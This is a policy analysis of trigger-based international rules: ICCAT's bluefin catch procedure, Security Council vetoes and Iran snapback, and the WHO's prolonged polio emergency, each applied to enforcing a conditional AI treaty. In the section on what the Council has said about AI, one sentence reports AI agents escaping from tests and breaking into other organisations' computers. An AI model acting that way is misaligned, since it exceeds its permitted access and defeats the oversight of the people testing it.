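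They first had to agree on what the rule should achieve. It was to give each stock at least a 60% chance of being neither overfished nor subject to overfishing after 30 years, and to keep the chance of the breeding stock falling below a danger level to 15% or less. They set that level at 40% of the size that supports the maximum yield. Within those limits, they wanted the largest and steadiest catches possible.

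Scientists then tested candidate rules by simulation. They built 48 computer models of the two stocks, each with different assumptions about uncertain facts, and ran each model 48 times over the years to 2052, producing 2,304 simulated futures for each rule. Nobody has to settle which model is true, because a rule can pass if it performs well enough across the whole set.

The governments still influenced the outcome by choosing the targets. They could have demanded a 90% chance of a healthy stock instead of 60%, which would have meant smaller catches. The scientists also tripled the weight of three western data series to avoid a steep fall in the typical western catch limit during the 2030s. As with the pandemic bonds, self-interest could affect the choice of numbers, but here any rule had to pass published tests.

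Every three years the scientists apply the rule, and the commission "shall then adopt" the result, except in "exceptional circumstances", meaning events the simulations did not allow for. The scientific committee checks for these each year, and the governments cannot declare them on their own.

### A worked example

The eastern rule uses five measures of how plentiful the fish are: two aerial surveys, a survey of larvae, and catch rates from fixed traps and from Japanese longline boats. The scientists scale each measure so that its average over a past reference period is 1. They then combine the measures into a single index, giving more weight to the more informative ones, and average the result over three years.

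For 2026, and with the simplifying assumption that the index stood at 1 in 2017, the target catch in tonnes is about

target = 65,000 × index, if the index is 1 or more,

target = 65,000 × index², if the index is below 1.

Squaring makes the target fall faster than the stock once fish become scarce. At an index of 0.7, for example, the target is 49% of 65,000 tonnes, not 70%.

The rule then softens the change from the old limit:

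new limit = old limit × √(target ÷ old limit).

The limit cannot rise by more than 20% or fall by more than 35% at a time, and it stays the same if the change would be under 1,000 tonnes. With an old limit of 40,000 tonnes, the results are:

| Index | Target (tonnes) | New limit (tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 65,000 | 48,000 | +20%, the maximum |
| 0.9 | 52,650 | 45,900 | +15% |
| 0.8 | 41,600 | 40,000 | None, because the rise would be under 1,000 tonnes |
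| 0.7 | 31,850 | 35,700 | −11% |
| 0.4 | 10,400 | 26,000 | −35%, the maximum |

The limit can rise even when the index is below 1 because the rule plans for heavier fishing in the east. The 65,000-tonne figure is the 2020 catch of about 35,000 tonnes multiplied by a factor that grows from 1.235 in 2023 to 2.051 in 2027.

The bottom row of the table shows the drawback of keeping catch limits stable. Even after the stock has crashed, the fleets may still take two and a half times the target, and that limit holds for three years. A limit for 2026 to 2028 also rests on measurements from 2022 to 2024, so a collapse that began in 2025 would not affect it. The rule passed simulations that included these delays and caps, but in a crash of a kind the models did not include, protecting the fish would depend on the scientists' annual check.

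### Have governments followed the rule?

The first limits under the rule were easy to accept. The eastern limit rose from 36,000 to 40,570 tonnes and the western one stayed at 2,726, according to a report by an observer from CCSBT (2023), the commission for southern bluefin tuna. The governments set the next limits in Seville in November 2025, and a press release from ICCAT (2025) gives the totals.

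| Stock and years | Result of the rule (tonnes) | Limit adopted (tonnes) | Change from previous limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern, 2023–2025 | 40,570 | 40,570 | +13% |
| Western, 2023–2025 | 2,726 | 2,726 | None |
| Eastern, 2026–2028 | 48,403 | 48,403 | +19% |
| Western, 2026–2028 | 2,568 | 3,081.6 | +13% |

*ICCAT*, a commentary by the European fishing industry association Europêche, notes that the new eastern quota was the highest the scientists had recommended. In the west, the rule called for a 6% cut, but the governments adopted a 13% increase.

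They could point to some scientific disagreement. In April 2025, ICCAT's bluefin scientists reviewed a new estimate of the western breeding stock, based on genetic tests for close relatives among sampled fish. The fewer relatives the tests find, the larger the population is likely to be. The meeting's report (ICCAT, 2025) describes the estimate as important but leaves open whether it amounted to exceptional circumstances, and the full scientific committee could not agree on this later in the year either.

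The procedure covers that situation. The western decision, also from ICCAT (2025), acknowledges that the rule's result "shall be used" when nobody has confirmed exceptional circumstances, and that this result was 2,568 tonnes. It also notes that a catch of up to 120% of the rule's result does not count as an exceptional circumstance. The governments set the limit at exactly 120% of 2,568 tonnes. They thus treated a tolerance for slightly exceeding the rule's result as permission to exceed it, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to adopt that result.

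This left no margin for error. Within weeks, in January 2026, the United States told ICCAT that it would stop counting recreational catches towards its quota of 1,572 tonnes and reserve the whole quota for commercial boats. On any ordinary reading, this meant it would exceed the limit. ICCAT's *Letter from the United States Delegation regarding recreational catches* (2026) includes replies from Canada, the EU and Japan, which all rejected the US interpretation because the simulations had counted every fish killed, whoever caught it. Canada warned that the procedure would no longer be valid, and the EU argued that any catch above the limit would trigger exceptional circumstances.

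Japan put 2024 American recreational catches at 451 tonnes. If they stay at that level and every country fills its quota, the total western catch will be about 3,530 tonnes, 38% more than the rule allows. ICCAT's secretariat and the chair of its bluefin panel also disagreed with the American interpretation, but neither has the authority to rule on what a recommendation means.

Even so, the governments followed the rule three times out of four, and the one departure was much smaller than the one in 2007, when the limit was almost double the advice. But all three results they accepted let them keep or raise the limit, so they gave up very little by complying. The cut they refused was only 158 tonnes, a far smaller sacrifice than the complete stop that a conditional AI treaty would require.

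### Other tuna stocks

Bluefin is the most notorious case and may not be typical. ICCAT has used pre-agreed rules for northern albacore since 2017. It added a rule for North Atlantic swordfish in 2024, according to its website on these procedures, and one for western skipjack in 2025.

The commission for southern bluefin (CCSBT) has also used a management procedure, and its stock is rebuilding ahead of schedule. In 2026 CCSBT put the stock's capacity to reproduce at 28% of its original level, up from 23% three years earlier. In this case the scientists agreed that an exceptional circumstance had occurred, an unusually high catch rate in 2025, and the governments took that advice into account when they set the catch limit for 2027 to 2029.

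In the eastern Pacific, governments agreed in September 2026 on a rule for Pacific bluefin that will automatically reduce catches if the stock declines again. De Augustinis reports that at the same meeting they failed to agree on such a rule for bigeye, yellowfin and skipjack.

Atlantic yellowfin shows what can happen when governments agree on a total catch limit but not on how to divide it. The limit is 110,000 tonnes (NOAA Fisheries, 2023). *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (Bylett, 2026) reports that catches have exceeded it for twelve years and that in November 2026 the governments again failed to settle who should catch less. Bluefin has national quotas, but its formula does not set them. ISSF, a foundation that promotes sustainable tuna fishing, complains in *Mixed Results at ICCAT 2025* (2025) that bargaining over bluefin took up so much of the Seville meeting that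 other reforms had to wait.

These cases can't show how often tuna commissions follow scientific advice, because there are few of them and they may well have attracted attention for being unusual. They do make it implausible that governments always ignore the advice, since governments have accepted scientific limits for several stocks, most readily when the fish were recovering and the limits could rise.

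## Security Council findings and the veto

The UN Security Council must make a finding before it can order sanctions or authorise war, but no amount of evidence obliges it to make one. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto the finding.

### From finding to force

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It must do this before it can adopt enforcement measures, according to *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a UN guide to the Council's practice. It may then use Article 41 to impose measures short of force, such as trade embargoes or cuts in transport and communications. If it considers these inadequate, Article 42 allows military action. Article 25 obliges all UN members to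 carry out the Council's decisions. The Charter's drafters expected governments to place troops at the Council's disposal, but no government ever signed the necessary agreement, so the Council authorises willing states to use force instead.

Under Article 40, before deciding on sanctions or force, the Council may call on the parties to accept provisional measures that do not affect their legal rights. An order to suspend a training run while testers examined the model would be such a measure.

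A determination needs nine votes and no veto. The five permanent members therefore need the support of at least four of the ten elected members, and any seven members can block a resolution by abstaining. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but in the Council's long-standing practice, a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto.

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace or list factors the Council must consider, as the WHO's Director-General must. No scientific committee advises the Council. No court can compel it to vote, although the words "shall determine" in Article 39 sound like a duty. In 1995 the appeals judges of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression.

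The rule on conflicts of interest is also weak. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. A permanent member accused of aggression can therefore veto a finding against it.

### Fast, slow and blocked decisions

| Crisis | What the Council determined | What followed |
|---|---|---|
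| Korea, 1950 | A breach of the peace, on the day of the invasion | A recommendation two days later to help South Korea repel the attack, then a force under American command |
| Iraq, 1990 | A breach of international peace and security, on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait | A trade embargo after four days; authority to use force after almost four months |
| Rwanda, 1994 | A threat to peace and security in the region, after nearly six weeks of genocide | An arms embargo and approval for 5,500 peacekeepers, most of whom arrived too late |
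| Syria, from 2011 | That the use of chemical weapons there was a threat to peace, in 2013 | Removal of the declared chemical weapons; vetoes of later sanctions |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Nothing about the invasion | A Russian veto, then action in the General Assembly and outside the UN |

The Council was able to decide quickly on Korea because the Soviet Union happened to be absent and could not veto the resolutions. It had been boycotting the Council since January 1950 because the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat. It returned on 1 August and blocked further action.

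In 1990 no permanent member was willing to use its veto to protect Iraq. The Council adopted Resolution 660 on 2 August, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, and imposed an embargo on 6 August. On 29 November it authorised "all necessary means" to free Kuwait if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. China abstained from that vote, and an American-led coalition began bombing two days after the deadline.

Nobody vetoed action on Rwanda. The killing began on 7 April 1994, and on 21 April the Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force from about 2,500 to 270. It did not determine that the situation was a threat to peace until 17 May, in Resolution 918, which also imposed an arms embargo. Rwanda's government held an elected seat at the time and voted against the embargo. By 25 July, the genocide was over and about 800,000 people had died. The enlarged force still had only about 550 troops, according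 to an inquiry that the UN later commissioned. The Council could have acted at any point, but the governments with capable armies did not want to send them.

Russia used its veto more than a dozen times over Syria, often joined by China. The main exception came after a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, when Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. In Resolution 2118, the Council adopted the plan and decided to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply, but those measures needed another vote. When Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions for chemical attacks in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them. That autumn, Russia also vetoed an extension for the investigators assigned to identify who had used the weapons.

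The Ukrainian case was the simplest. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, while it held the Council's rotating presidency, and the next day it vetoed a resolution deploring its aggression. Eleven members voted in favour, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

Because these cases are famous, they may exaggerate how often the Council fails. They still show that its speed has depended much more on the interests of powerful members than on the scale of the harm or the quality of the evidence, which was as clear for the invasion of Ukraine as for the invasion of Kuwait.

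### How far "threat to the peace" can stretch

Because the Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", the Council can apply the term to dangers that involve no army. In Resolution 1540 (2004), it treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as such a threat and required every state to pass laws keeping these weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. No particular crisis triggered the resolution, and the duties have no end date.

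Ten years later, in Resolution 2177, the Council determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. It adopted the resolution unanimously on 18 September 2014, six weeks after the WHO declared an emergency, and about 130 states sponsored the text. The Council called on governments to lift travel bans and send help but imposed no sanctions, so the finding brought mainly attention and money.

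The Council took much longer to respond to COVID-19. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a worldwide ceasefire on 23 March 2020, but the United States and China spent the next few months arguing over whether a resolution should mention the WHO. The Council adopted Resolution 2532 on 1 July, a hundred days after his appeal and five months after the WHO's declaration. The resolution demanded a halt to fighting in the conflicts on the Council's agenda, but described the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" international peace and security, which is Chapter VI language and falls short of an Article 39 determination. The pandemic was far larger than the Ebola outbreak, but two permanent members were quarrelling over who was to blame for it.

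In December 2021 Russia vetoed a modest resolution on climate change. Ireland and Niger had proposed that the UN take climate risks into account in its work on preventing conflict. Twelve members voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained.

The Council could therefore determine that an uncontrolled AI system is a threat to the peace. The legal term is broad enough to allow this, so the obstacle would be getting the votes.

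### How snapback reverses the veto

In 2015 the Security Council approved a procedure under which a veto, which normally prevents new sanctions, could restore earlier ones on Iran. Iran had agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other governments needed a way to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal, and the Western governments did not want to depend on Russian and Chinese votes.

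The text of Resolution 2231 appears in United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The procedure, known as snapback, works as follows:

1. A state that is a participant in the deal notifies the Council of something it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president must.
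3. If the Council adopts the resolution, the relief continues.
4. If it does not, for whatever reason, six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The complaining state can stop the process by telling the Council that the problem has been resolved.

| | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council votes on | Imposing sanctions | Keeping sanctions lifted |
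| Result of a veto, or of too few votes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Who can use a veto to get their way | Friends of the accused state | The accusers |

A permanent member that took part in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal could restore UN sanctions on its own by making a complaint and then vetoing the resolution to continue sanctions relief. It had to believe that Iran had broken the deal, but it didn't need an expert finding. Russia and China accepted this procedure when the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231 in 2015. They risked little, because the procedure applied only to Iran and was due to expire after ten years. In paragraph 27 of Resolution 2231, the Council also decided that the deal's provisions should not set a precedent for any other state.

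Snapback had another weakness. The same text records Iran's statement that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds for abandoning its commitments. The threat of snapback could therefore restrain Iran for years, but carrying it out would probably end the agreement it was meant to protect.

### The failed attempt of 2020 and the successful one of 2025

The United States was the first to try to restore the sanctions, in August 2020, two years after President Trump had pulled out of the deal. The remaining participants and the Council's president argued that the United States no longer had the right to use the procedure. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but Guterres wrote that the position was too uncertain for him to proceed, according to Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Resolution 2231 had made the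 vote automatic but did not name anyone to decide who could start the process.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the procedure was due to expire. By then Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council, states that the three had offered to postpone snapback if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They said Iran had not taken up the offer.

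South Korea, as president of the Council, put the required resolution to a vote on 19 September. AP (2025) reported that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later, a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT, the evening of 27 September in New York.

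The proposal to continue sanctions relief fell five votes short, so no veto was needed to block it. The reversed default still decided the outcome. If the nine members who voted against the proposal had instead needed to pass a new sanctions resolution, they would have had exactly enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

China, Iran and Russia called the notification "null and void". They argued that the three European governments had sided with the United States after it left the deal, had kept some of their own sanctions on Iran, and had not exhausted the deal's procedure for settling disputes. The last argument is weaker, because the European governments had begun that procedure in January 2020 and Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use it. The complaint about their conduct is harder to dismiss, since a state that breaks an agreement should not normally be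 able to enforce it. But nobody had the authority to rule on either argument. On 18 October, when the resolution would otherwise have expired, China, Iran and Russia declared that the Council's involvement in Iran's nuclear programme was over.

### Sanctions without a working committee

The restored resolutions ban arms deals with Iran, freeze assets abroad and prohibit uranium enrichment and the development of ballistic missiles. Their restoration also revived a sanctions committee made up of all the Council's members and a panel of experts to report violations. Both bodies depend on decisions that Russia and China can block.

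The committee works by consensus and had held no meetings by June 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political affairs chief, proposed eight experts for the panel, which shows that UN staff treated the sanctions as restored, unlike in 2020. Russia and China blocked the appointments and an American proposal to update the list of sanctioned people and companies. They could not stop the Council from discussing Iran in March, because they lost the procedural vote eleven to two and the veto does not apply to such votes.

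*Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (AP, 2026) reports that the two countries then ended the panel on 17 September 2026 by vetoing a one-year extension of its mandate, which eleven Council members had supported. The panel had existed on paper for a year without any members. Only the week before the veto, the IAEA's board had voted to refer Iran to the Council for breaking its nuclear obligations, according to *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026).

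With no panel, it is hard to know how many states apply the sanctions. The EU restored its own matching measures within days. Forty countries joined the United States in Prague in January 2026 to discuss how to carry out the resolutions, according to Iran Watch's *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* (2026). By June the committee had received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, so some governments evidently considered the freeze binding. China and Russia responded to each request by repeating that they did not consider it binding. The United States accuses Russia of breaching the resolutions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters that January, according to VOA, an American government broadcaster.

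The sanctions have not clearly changed Iran's behaviour either. After they returned, Iran announced that it would suspend a new inspection agreement with the IAEA (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The United States and Israel had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and they began a longer campaign in February 2026. After that, nobody could separate the effects of the sanctions from those of the war.

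Snapback protected the decision to restore sanctions from a veto, but not the work needed to carry it out. Its designers could have protected more of that work by keeping a panel of experts in place throughout the ten years, with members already appointed and a mandate that lasted until the Council voted to end it.

### Ways round a veto

The oldest way around a veto is the General Assembly's Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950, which the United States promoted after the Soviet Union returned to the Council. If disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting, the Assembly can meet in emergency session and recommend collective measures, including the use of force after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Nine Council members can call the session, and permanent members cannot veto the call because the vote is procedural.

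The Uniting for Peace procedure, which lets the General Assembly act when a veto blocks the Security Council, worked best over Suez in 1956. Britain and France, which had joined Israel's attack on Egypt, vetoed a call for withdrawal. Within days, the Assembly demanded a ceasefire and created the UN's first large peacekeeping force, and British and French troops left before the end of the year. But the United States was also putting heavy financial pressure on Britain, which probably mattered more. Assembly recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority and are not binding. In March 2022, the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not comply.

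Since April 2022 the General Assembly has also held a debate within ten working days of any veto, under a rule that Liechtenstein led the campaign for. China and Russia were the first to explain their vetoes under the rule, after blocking tighter sanctions on North Korea that May. The debate makes a veto more embarrassing but cannot reverse it, and the vetoes over Iran suggest that embarrassment is not enough to deter Russia and China.

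Governments can also act outside the UN. Western countries froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022 without asking the Council. Such sanctions can be severe, but they do not bind other countries, and China and India continued to trade with Russia. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and eleven countries later set up their own monitoring team. Some Western governments may now do the same for Iran. Such a team can publish evidence, but the governments it accuses can dismiss it as partisan more easily than they could a UN panel.

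Using force without the Council's authority is the most dangerous alternative. NATO did this in 1999 when it bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo, and lawyers still disagree about whether the bombing was legal. A blocked Council may therefore leave enforcement decisions to whichever states are strong enough to act without it.

### What the Council has said about AI

The Council first met to discuss AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. On 23 September 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. The speakers included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked in July. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026)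 quotes Yoshua Bengio telling the ambassadors that "the dangers are real and imminent".

Some of the proposals would supply parts of a trigger-activated regime. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting system, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for rapid reporting and common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways for states to evaluate and verify advanced systems.

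The permanent members disagreed on what to do. France argued that AI belongs on the Council's agenda because it makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). He also rejected rapid progress as a reason to pause, Shang and Tan report for Xinhua (*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026, in Chinese). The Russian delegate said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. China called for shared global governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026), a position that is easier to take for a country whose companies are not in the lead.

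The Council returned to AI on 24 November in a debate on drones and modern warfare, where Guterres said that "killer robots must have no place in our future" (UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)). None of these meetings ended in an Article 39 determination.

### Two vetoes over any AI finding

The United States and China both have leading AI companies and Security Council vetoes. If testing institutes found an unacceptable risk in a model being trained in California and the company refused to stop, the United States could veto a resolution calling the training a threat to the peace, even if the other fourteen members voted for it. China could do the same for a model in Shanghai. Neither would have to abstain, because Chapter VII has no rule requiring it.

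Some AI proposals nevertheless leave enforcement to the Council. Finke reports that, under the more conventional of two approaches in the literature on agreements to limit AI, violations might lead to sanctions or a referral to the Security Council. A referral could work against a country that no permanent member wanted to protect. If the United States and China had agreed on a halt and a third country began training a prohibited model, the Council could order every UN member to stop selling that country chips, and Resolution 1540 would be a useful precedent. The Council is thus better suited to extending a US-Chinese agreement to other countries than to enforcing it against either power.

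The other approach would use technology to give the parties shared control of the digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that each could halt the others' development by withholding its own key. Like snapback, this would require agreement to continue rather than agreement to stop. It would also avoid the problem of the empty Iran panel, because no committee would have to carry out the halt. But Russia and China accepted snapback when it applied only to Iran, whereas shared keys would require the United States and China each to give a rival the power to shut down one of its own most valuable industries. Finke does not assume that such keys will exist, and expects that without them the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

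## Polio and emergencies that do not end

The WHO declared the international spread of polio an emergency on 5 May 2014 and has never lifted the declaration. The accompanying advice expires every three months, and the WHO keeps renewing it. Wild polio has become much rarer since 2014, and viruses descended from the oral vaccine now cause most cases of paralysis from the disease.

### How an emergency ends

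Temporary recommendations expire three months after the Director-General issues them, unless he extends them. The emergency itself has no expiry date and lasts until the Director-General, after hearing from the Emergency Committee, decides that it is over. When Tedros ended the COVID-19 and mpox emergencies in May 2023, the temporary recommendations for both diseases stayed in place for three more months. If a Director-General did nothing for three months, the recommendations would lapse but the emergency would continue.

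The regulations have no separate test for ending an emergency, so the committee asks whether the event still meets the original definition.

Article 15 does contain a stricter limit. Temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the Director-General determined the emergency, which for polio was the Assembly of May 2015. But at each review the Director-General determines that polio "continues to constitute" an emergency. The WHO seems to treat this as restarting the count, which would mean the limit does little to restrain the Director-General.

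### Standing recommendations

The regulations also provide for standing recommendations, which Nannini and Burci (2024), in *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, describe as advice for "routine or periodic application" against a specific, continuing risk. Standing recommendations can include the same measures as temporary ones and are also non-binding, but they do not require an emergency, and the regulations set no time limit for them.

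The procedure is more demanding, however. The Director-General must first consult a Review Committee of independent experts and then submit the recommendations to the World Health Assembly, where every member state can comment on them.

The WHO first issued standing recommendations in August 2023, for COVID-19 and mpox. It advised governments, for example, to keep reporting COVID-19 deaths and genetic sequences and to maintain laboratories that could detect mpox. As of February 2024, the COVID-19 recommendations were due to run until 30 April 2025 and the mpox recommendations until 20 August 2024. Tedros declared the second mpox emergency on 14 August 2024, six days before the mpox recommendations were due to expire. They had not contained mpox, but they also had not prevented the WHO from declaring another emergency.

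### The declaration of 2014

When the WHO declared the polio emergency, ten countries had active transmission of the wild virus. Three of them, Pakistan, Cameroon and Syria, had exported it since January, during polio's usual low season. Case numbers were small. At that day's press conference, Bruce Aylward, the WHO official responsible for polio, reported 417 cases for 2013 and 74 so far in 2014, 59 of them in Pakistan (WHO, *Polio Presser*, 2014). He said eradication was otherwise going extremely well.

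The fourteen committee members were unanimous. According to WHO (2014), they feared that unchecked spread "could result in failure to eradicate" the disease. This was an unusual reason for an emergency because it depended less on the harm polio was doing than on the threat to a nearly finished eradication project, and that threat lasts until the project is complete.

The WHO asked the three exporting countries to declare national emergencies. It also asked them to ensure that all residents, and visitors staying longer than four weeks, received a dose of polio vaccine between four weeks and twelve months before travelling abroad and carried a certificate to prove it. It asked the other seven infected countries to declare national emergencies too, but only to encourage travellers to get vaccinated. An exporting country could drop the measures after twelve months without new exports, or after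 six if it could document a thorough vaccination effort. Helen Rees, who chaired the committee, stressed that the recommendations were temporary and that the Director-General would review them in three months.

### Wild and vaccine-derived virus

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened poliovirus. Where many children are unvaccinated, the weakened virus can pass from child to child long enough to mutate and regain the ability to paralyse. Scientists call the result circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus, and its spread is a sign that too few children are vaccinated.

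Poliovirus has three types. Nobody has detected wild type 2 since 1999, so countries removed type 2 from the routine oral vaccine by 1 May 2016. Children born since then have had less immunity to it in the gut, where the virus multiplies, and vaccine-derived type 2 has spread among them. Infection Control Today reported that by May 2016 the committee was reviewing both vaccine-derived and wild virus and regarded any further spread of type 2 as an emergency. By November 2021 type 2 had infected 30 countries, according to WHO's *Statement of the Thirtieth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2021).

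| Period | Wild cases | Vaccine-derived cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 417 | Not yet part of the committee's review |
| 2021, to early November | 2 | 420 (type 2 only) |
| 2024 | 99 | 463 |
| 2025 | 40 | 202 |

Vaccine-derived virus caused 83% of polio cases in 2025. The 2014 declaration covered only wild virus. The WHO never made a new declaration, but it now finds that the situation "continues" to be an emergency for both types.

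The response to these outbreaks also causes a few new ones. Since 2021, countries have used more than two billion doses of a more stable type 2 vaccine, which has produced 42 new vaccine-derived strains, or about one per 50 million doses. Most affected countries have stopped their outbreaks with three or fewer vaccination campaigns, so using the vaccine is clearly worth the risk. But while campaigns keep missing children, new strains will keep emerging and the committee will have reason to renew the emergency.

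### The emergency in 2026

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from WHO's *Statement of the forty-fourth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The 2025 figures may rise because border closures have kept Afghan samples from reaching the laboratory in Pakistan since October 2025, and samples from Yemen are also delayed. The committee agreed unanimously in January 2026 that polio was still a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

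It reached the same view of the PHEIC in May, again unanimously, according to The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic*. The WHO did not announce this until 25 August. *Public Health Emergency Status*, a page from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the vaccination programme, dates the three-month extension from May, so it had nearly expired when the public heard of it.

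The committee held its 46th meeting on 30 September 2026, and the WHO published the outcome on 13 November. TravelHealthPro's *Polio*, British advice for travellers, still lists the emergency and names 21 countries and territories whose status changed. *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, 2026) reports that five outbreaks in Africa have closed this year.

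The advice has become stricter since 2014. Countries in the highest-risk group should now also stop residents from leaving without proof of vaccination. In October 2025 laboratories found wild virus, related to a strain from Kandahar, in two sewage samples from Hamburg, which put Germany in the same group as Afghanistan and Pakistan. Taken literally, the WHO's advice was that Germany should declare a national emergency at the level of its head of government and turn back unvaccinated residents at its airports.

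### What keeping the emergency has achieved

Supporters of the emergency can point to how quickly polio returns. If wild virus had been the only concern, November 2021 would have been the best time to end it. There had been two wild cases that year, both in January. The committee advised continuing because of the remaining risks in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the WHO agreed on 5 November. Malawi's first wild case, caused by a virus from Pakistan, was dated two weeks later. Mozambique also had cases, and Pakistan had 20 in 2022. Afghanistan and Pakistan, the two endemic countries, together had 99 in 2024.

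The committee was therefore right that polio remained a threat. But the virus reached southern Africa while the emergency, including the advice to vaccinate everyone leaving Pakistan, was in force, so the episode is poor evidence that the emergency contained the virus.

The emergency is also supposed to put pressure on governments. In 2014 Aylward said that a country which ignored the recommendations would cause "serious concern" and might face further measures. In 2021 Senegal had still not started a vaccination response almost a year after detecting vaccine-derived virus. The committee urged it to declare a national emergency "as a means of invigorating response efforts", which suggests that the international emergency had not had that effect. In 2026 the committee complained that infected countries were still inconsistent about declaring national emergencies.

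The declaration's effect on funding is harder to judge, because donors had been paying for eradication for about 25 years before the WHO declared an emergency. The partnership approved a budget of $786 million for 2026, according to GPEI's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025), and donors pledged $1.9 billion in December 2025, according to Rotary Belux's *Polio vaccination campaign*. Even so, the committee put the programme's shortfall at nearly 30%. Ending the declaration might still suggest to donors that the work was done, at a time when health budgets are shrinking.

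### The committee's own doubts

The objection to a permanent emergency is partly legal. A PHEIC must be an "extraordinary event", and it is hard to call something extraordinary after more than twelve years. In October 2020, in a statement carried by ReliefWeb, the committee recognised "concerns regarding the lengthy duration" of the emergency but said that the current situation was extraordinary. It acknowledged the concerns again in November 2021.

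In WHO's *Statement of the thirty-fourth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023), the members raised the possibility of a Review Committee and standing recommendations. In August 2023 they discussed the idea again but thought it too early to end the emergency, according to CGTN (2023). They mentioned the idea once more in December. The March 2026 statement contains nothing about the length of the emergency or standing recommendations.

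The committee has repeatedly pushed back the period it considers decisive. In November 2021 it thought the next three months would be critical. In early 2023 it thought the same of the next six months, and in January 2026 of the low season that ended in May. The programme once aimed to end both wild polio and type 2 outbreaks by the end of 2023. Its targets are now 2026 for wild transmission and 2028 for the outbreaks.

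Critics also argue that governments take an emergency less seriously the longer it lasts. The uneven response to the committee's advice fits this argument, but governments might have ignored much of it in the first year as well. Germany is stronger evidence, because advice meant for countries with intense transmission now formally applies to a rich country with two positive sewage samples. When nobody expects a government to follow some recommendations, the others become easier to ignore.

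### Why the polio emergency persists

An emergency can last because the danger remains, because nobody knows what would count as its end, or because the status has become useful to the people who renew it. All three apply to polio to some extent.

The danger is real and explains why the WHO still gives advice, but not why the emergency continues. Standing recommendations, which exist for risks of this kind, could contain the same measures for travellers with the same legal force.

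The exit test is quite precise for individual countries but unclear for the emergency as a whole. A country normally stops counting as infected thirteen months after its last case or positive sample, and leaves the WHO's list after another twelve months on watch. No similar rule sets the number of infected countries or cases below which the emergency ends. In practice the test seems to be eradication. If the last type 2 outbreak stopped at the end of 2028 and the WHO waited for the last country to leave the list, the emergency would end in early 2031, more than sixteen years after it began.

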